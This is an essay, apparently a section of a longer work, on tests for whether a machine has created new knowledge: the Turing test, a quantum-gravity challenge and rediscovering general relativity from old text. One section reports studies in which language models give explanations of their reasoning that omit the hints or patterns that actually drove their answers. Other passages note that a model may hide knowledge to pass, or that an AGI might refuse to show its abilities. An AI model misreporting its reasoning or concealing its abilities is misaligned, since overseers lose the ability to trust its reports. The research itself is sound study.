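| Navier–Stokes with a force | OpenAI staff, from the Clay list | Lean, then mathematicians | Only in outline so far |
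| The October manuscripts | OpenAI staff, and possibly the model | Lean for about 42 per cent of the main results, mathematicians for the rest | Unclear for most |
| Yang–Mills existence | OpenAI, from the Clay list | Lean and five physicists | Not one the physicists fully understand |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Lean and independent mathematicians | Not yet |
| Enzyme system | Disputed | Unclear | Possibly, but its origin is disputed |
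| Kirgis and colleagues' two papers | The papers' authors | The same authors | None that they accepted |

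## How one could tell that a machine has created new knowledge

Mathematicians who agree that a machine's Navier–Stokes proof is correct can still disagree about whether the machine was thinking when it found the proof. Several proposed tests might settle such disagreements, ranging from five minutes of typed conversation to the rediscovery of general relativity.

### The Turing test

In 1950 Turing described a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. He then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. In the version now called the Turing test, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine, and both try to pass as human. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after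 five minutes.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) analyses 1,023 five-minute games with 284 participants. When the models were instructed to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-405B 56 per cent. Without those instructions, the figures were 36 and 38 per cent. Interrogators took ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, for the human 23 per cent of the time.

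Even when GPT-4.5 wasn't told to play a character, interrogators identified it correctly only 64 per cent of the time, which beat Turing's prediction of 70 per cent. But ELIZA missed that mark by only 7 points, so reaching it can't be strong evidence of thought. Telling GPT-4.5 to play a character also doubled its success rate without changing its weights, and a few lines about slang can't have made it twice as good at creating knowledge.

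The interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They were most accurate when they said something strange to see how the witnesses would react. Some correctly identified the human because that witness didn't know something an AI should have known, so a machine may have to hide its knowledge to pass.

Other researchers have had mixed results. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the judges' final answers were right in 17 of 36 games in Finnish, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. Guessing would give about the same result, though 36 games are too few to rule out a slight advantage for the judges. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, and only one participant mistook the model for a person. They called it premature to claim that a model had passed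 the test. Jones and Bergen point out that this test used an older model.

Deutsch objects that Turing's test requires a thinking judge. The judge must decide whether the machine thinks without being told what to look for, so the test can't replace an understanding of what thinking is. GPT-4.5's success with slang also supports his doubt that fooling judges is a sign of progress. Training a model to do better in such games might mostly improve its imitation of human typing errors.

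A harder conversation would be better evidence. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which the judge sets useful work instead of trying to spot a machine. The developers don't know the tasks in advance, so they can't tune the machine to them. The test would measure how broad a machine's abilities are, but a machine could do a lot of useful work without creating an explanation.

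### What Altman asked Deutsch

On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman was in Berlin to collect an award from the publisher Axel Springer. Its chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, asked him about his favourite book, Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by bringing Deutsch in live from Oxford (Telecomlive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*).

Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes Altman asking Deutsch to suppose that in a few years GPT-8 worked out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics. In his example, GPT-8 could also explain which problems it had been thinking about, why it had chosen this one and how it had solved it, but all this would still look like the output of a language model.

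Deutsch accepted that this would convince him. Press accounts differ on how much he conceded. Windows Central calls this a definitive test for AGI, while The Decoder describes it as convincing evidence of general intelligence, which is a weaker claim. The Decoder quotes him as saying that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story".

Deutsch can accept outputs such as the theory and the story as evidence of thinking, even though he holds that no test of outputs can define an AGI. He can hold that a brain cut off from all its inputs and outputs is still thinking, and also that a new theory of gravity is an excellent reason to believe that something thought of it. Altman's example isn't the kind of fixed target that Deutsch objects to, because nobody could write the correct answer down beforehand.

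Deutsch believes that creativity doesn't come in degrees. If he is right, one small explanation that a machine had really thought of should be as conclusive as a solution to quantum gravity. The advantage of quantum gravity is that nobody has solved it, so the machine can't have found the solution in its training text. A simpler explanation with an equally clear history should convince him too. He has also said that large language models are not the way to AGI, but his reply to Altman means that a language model could prove him wrong.

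Windows Central objects that a system could solve quantum gravity without mastering many other subjects. Deutsch could answer that anything able to create one deep explanation can create others once it learns the subject, but that answer relies on his theory of creativity, and the test was supposed to work without it. Experiments might also be unable to confirm the machine's theory, because physicists would need particles with about a million billion times the energy of those in the Large Hadron Collider to probe quantum gravity directly.

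### Can a machine's account of its own reasoning be trusted?

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained that it had carried the one, but it had added the numbers in another way. Miles Turpin and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 2023, when they gave language models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

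Models that write out their reasoning before they answer also often leave out what led them to the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints to the answer into some questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Later models may disclose more, but rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't by itself teach it to describe how it got them.

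People don't reliably explain their own choices either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings strongly preferred the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and when asked whether position had affected their choice, nearly all said no.

Einstein's accounts of special relativity were incomplete in a different way. *Gibbs and Einstein in 1902* (2026) notes that his 1905 paper had no references, and that his later accounts left out the groundwork of Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré. He also said he wasn't sure whether he had known about the Michelson–Morley experiment, which many textbooks present as his starting point. Nobody concludes from this that Einstein didn't think, so a discoverer's story, whether inaccurate or convincing, is weak evidence about whether the discoverer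 was thinking.

Researchers can check a machine's account of how it reached an idea in ways they can't check a person's. If GPT-8 attributed a theory to a particular paper, they could restore it to an earlier state, remove the paper and run it again. If it reached the theory just as easily, the account would probably be wrong. They could also read its notes and failed attempts. These checks would provide much more evidence than the account alone, though the researchers would still have to decide whether what they found was thinking.

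### Rediscovering general relativity

According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Demis Hassabis suggested testing a system by training it only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said that "if that is possible, that would be AGI".

*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* reports that Hassabis had earlier asked whether a system that plays Go like a champion could have invented the game. He wants a machine to come up with groundbreaking conjectures, and doesn't think solving an equation or somebody else's conjecture is enough (heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*). By that standard, even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't count.

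But 1911 is a generous date, because a machine given everything published by then would start with the idea that took Einstein furthest from Newton. That idea, which he published in 1907 and built his theory on, is that you can't tell gravity from acceleration inside a small closed room. In 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight, though by only half the amount that his finished theory gave.

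Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models are good at induction and getting good at deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, he thinks they can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does, but can't invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words. He concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. If so, a model could pass the 1911 test without making the leap that Zahavy considers essential, and a cutoff before 1907 would be fairer.

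### Making a model forget

We can't run the test by just telling a current model to pretend that it is 1911. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a study by Lopez-Lira and colleagues in which models recalled economic figures from their training even after being told to respect an earlier cutoff date.

Another way is to disguise the problem. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how this can fail. Its experiment gave a model with 20 billion weights pairs of rival explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence. With the real names, the model was right 87 per cent of the time. With the names disguised, it was right 48 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. Relativity was the exception, because the model got it right every time.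 The disguise had left in the expression

1 ÷ √(1 − *v*<sup>2</sup>)

which appears throughout special relativity and is recognisable whatever the letters stand for. So relativity may be one of the hardest discoveries to hide from a model that has already read about it.

The remaining option is to train a new model on old text alone. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions Machina Mirabilis, a recent attempt at Hassabis's test. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913.

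Luo and colleagues compared several of these models on multiple-choice science questions written for schools. On the harder of two sets, where guessing would score about 25 per cent, they got these results:

| Model | Text up to | Weights | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1875 | 1.22 billion | 22.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 27.9% |
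| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% |

A system that barely beats guessing at school science won't discover general relativity, even if some of the questions are unfair to a model whose training text stops in 1913. Luo and colleagues had very little text compared with Qwen3, which trained on about 36 trillion tokens, over 600 times the size of their collection. Much of the old text is also garbled. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on transcriptions by people. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent.

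Both collections are also mainly or entirely in English. Einstein published in German, and the geometry he needed was in a 1900 paper in French by Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita. A serious version of the test would have to include the physics journals he read, with their equations intact.

The most interesting result so far came when Levine and colleagues showed talkie some examples of Python, a language from 1991, and asked it to write more. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Its other correct programs were similarly simple. But its training text contained nothing about digital computers, so it had learned a little of an unfamiliar subject from a few examples.

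### When the future leaks in

A single sentence from after the cutoff could ruin the test. Old books often contain modern introductions or footnotes, and library catalogues sometimes give the wrong date. Levine and colleagues built a filter for such text, but an early version of talkie could still identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936. The 13-billion-weight version reproduced facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

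Later knowledge can also get in when developers train a model to answer questions. Levine and colleagues used Claude to grade talkie's replies, and this training left an earlier version of talkie answering in lists. A grader trained on texts about general relativity might also reward answers that lean towards it. Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule for the answers they trained TypewriterLM on. Every word, apart from common ones such as "the", had to appear in a passage from before 1914. Claude still wrote some of the questions, which people then checked.

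*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) states that the text used to test a model must be statistically independent of the text used to train it. The training text includes the examples that teach the model to answer questions as well as the books.

To look for leaks, both teams measured how well their models predicted short descriptions of historical events. The models did worse on events after their cutoffs, which suggests that the filtering mostly worked. But an average over thousands of events wouldn't reveal a single leaked footnote about curved space.

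The people running the test could also leak the answer. Levine and colleagues counted a programming problem as solved if any of talkie's 100 attempts was right. That is a reasonable way to measure what a small model can do, but a bad way to test whether a model can come up with general relativity. If a model produced a million theories and a physicist picked out the one that looked like Einstein's, the physicist would have done the criticism. The model would have to choose its best theory itself, and the testers would have to word the question without hinting at which facts turned out to matter.

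### Could training have found it?

In April 2026, Dwarkesh Patel discussed with the physicist Michael Nielsen whether training could have discovered general relativity. Patel imagined somebody in 1500 training a network on the positions of the planets. Astronomers at that time put the Earth at the centre and made their predictions fit by adding epicycles, small circles on top of the planets' main circles. Patel thought the network would just find more epicycles. Putting the Sun at the centre doesn't immediately make the predictions more accurate, so training that only reduces the error wouldn't steer the network towards it.

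Something similar happened with Mercury, whose orbit turns by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2.00000016, instead of Newton's 2. This turns the orbit by an extra π × 0.00000016 radians, or about 0.104 arcseconds, each time Mercury goes round, which adds up to 43 arcseconds over the roughly 415 orbits in a century. Training could easily find a number like this, but the number explains nothing, and better calculations of the Moon's motion later ruled it out.

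Nielsen was less pessimistic than Patel. He suggested that a complicated model might reach a better theory if people forced it to become simpler and simpler. He also pointed out that Einstein started from a conflict between two theories, not from an error in the data. According to special relativity, no influence can travel faster than light, but in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly at any distance. A machine that had read about both theories might also notice the conflict, without any new measurements.

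However, noticing a conflict isn't enough to know which theory to give up. In the 1990s the Pioneer spacecraft were not quite where physicists expected them to be, and some wondered whether general relativity was wrong. The accepted explanation is that the spacecraft gave off slightly more heat in one direction than in the other. Nielsen said that most such anomalies turn out like this, and that nobody can tell in advance which ones will lead to a new theory. He therefore thinks science has to keep many lines of research going for a long time.

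A quick test might reject a machine's new idea even if the idea is right. In the third century BC, Aristarchus proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun. Athenians objected that the stars should then appear to shift during the year, and nobody measured that shift until 1838.

### What a pass or a failure would leave undecided

Invented worlds would avoid many of these problems. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* suggests giving a machine an artificial world with hidden laws and seeing whether it can find a simple theory of them. Nobody has written about those laws, so even the most capable current models could be tested this way. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) divides the work into four steps: finding a regularity, stating it so that others can use it, making predictions, and reviewing the result. Scoring each step separately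 could show where a model goes wrong.

| Test | If the machine passes, we still don't know | If it fails, we still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Whether it can create explanations or only talk like a person | Whether it thinks but is bad at pretending to be human |
| Quantum gravity, with its story | Whether the story is true, and whether it can do the same in other subjects | Whether it could solve an easier problem |
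| General relativity from old text | Whether a leak or a hint gave it the answer | Whether it had too little text, or text that was too badly garbled |
| Invented worlds | Whether it can choose a problem for itself, or cope with laws unlike those its designers thought of | Whether it would do better in the real world, which it knows more about |

A machine's failure to create new knowledge is especially hard to interpret, because a thinking machine might also fail. The physicists alive in 1911 could all think, but almost none of them discovered general relativity. Deutsch adds that an AGI could refuse to show what it can do. He regards disobedience as a mark of a thinking machine but sees no way to test for it, because a machine that disobeyed when asked to would be doing what it was told.

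If machines found new theories in invented worlds and rediscovered old ones, but made no comparable advance in real physics, the cause might be the physics rather than the machines. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* suggests that the remaining theories might be too complicated, or impossible to test by experiment.

For a pass to count against the necessity claim, the machine's builders must also have had no theory of how thought creates knowledge. This would be fairly easy to check for a model trained on old books. Luo and colleagues, for example, have published TypewriterLM's weights, its training text and the procedure they used, and no such theory guided its design.
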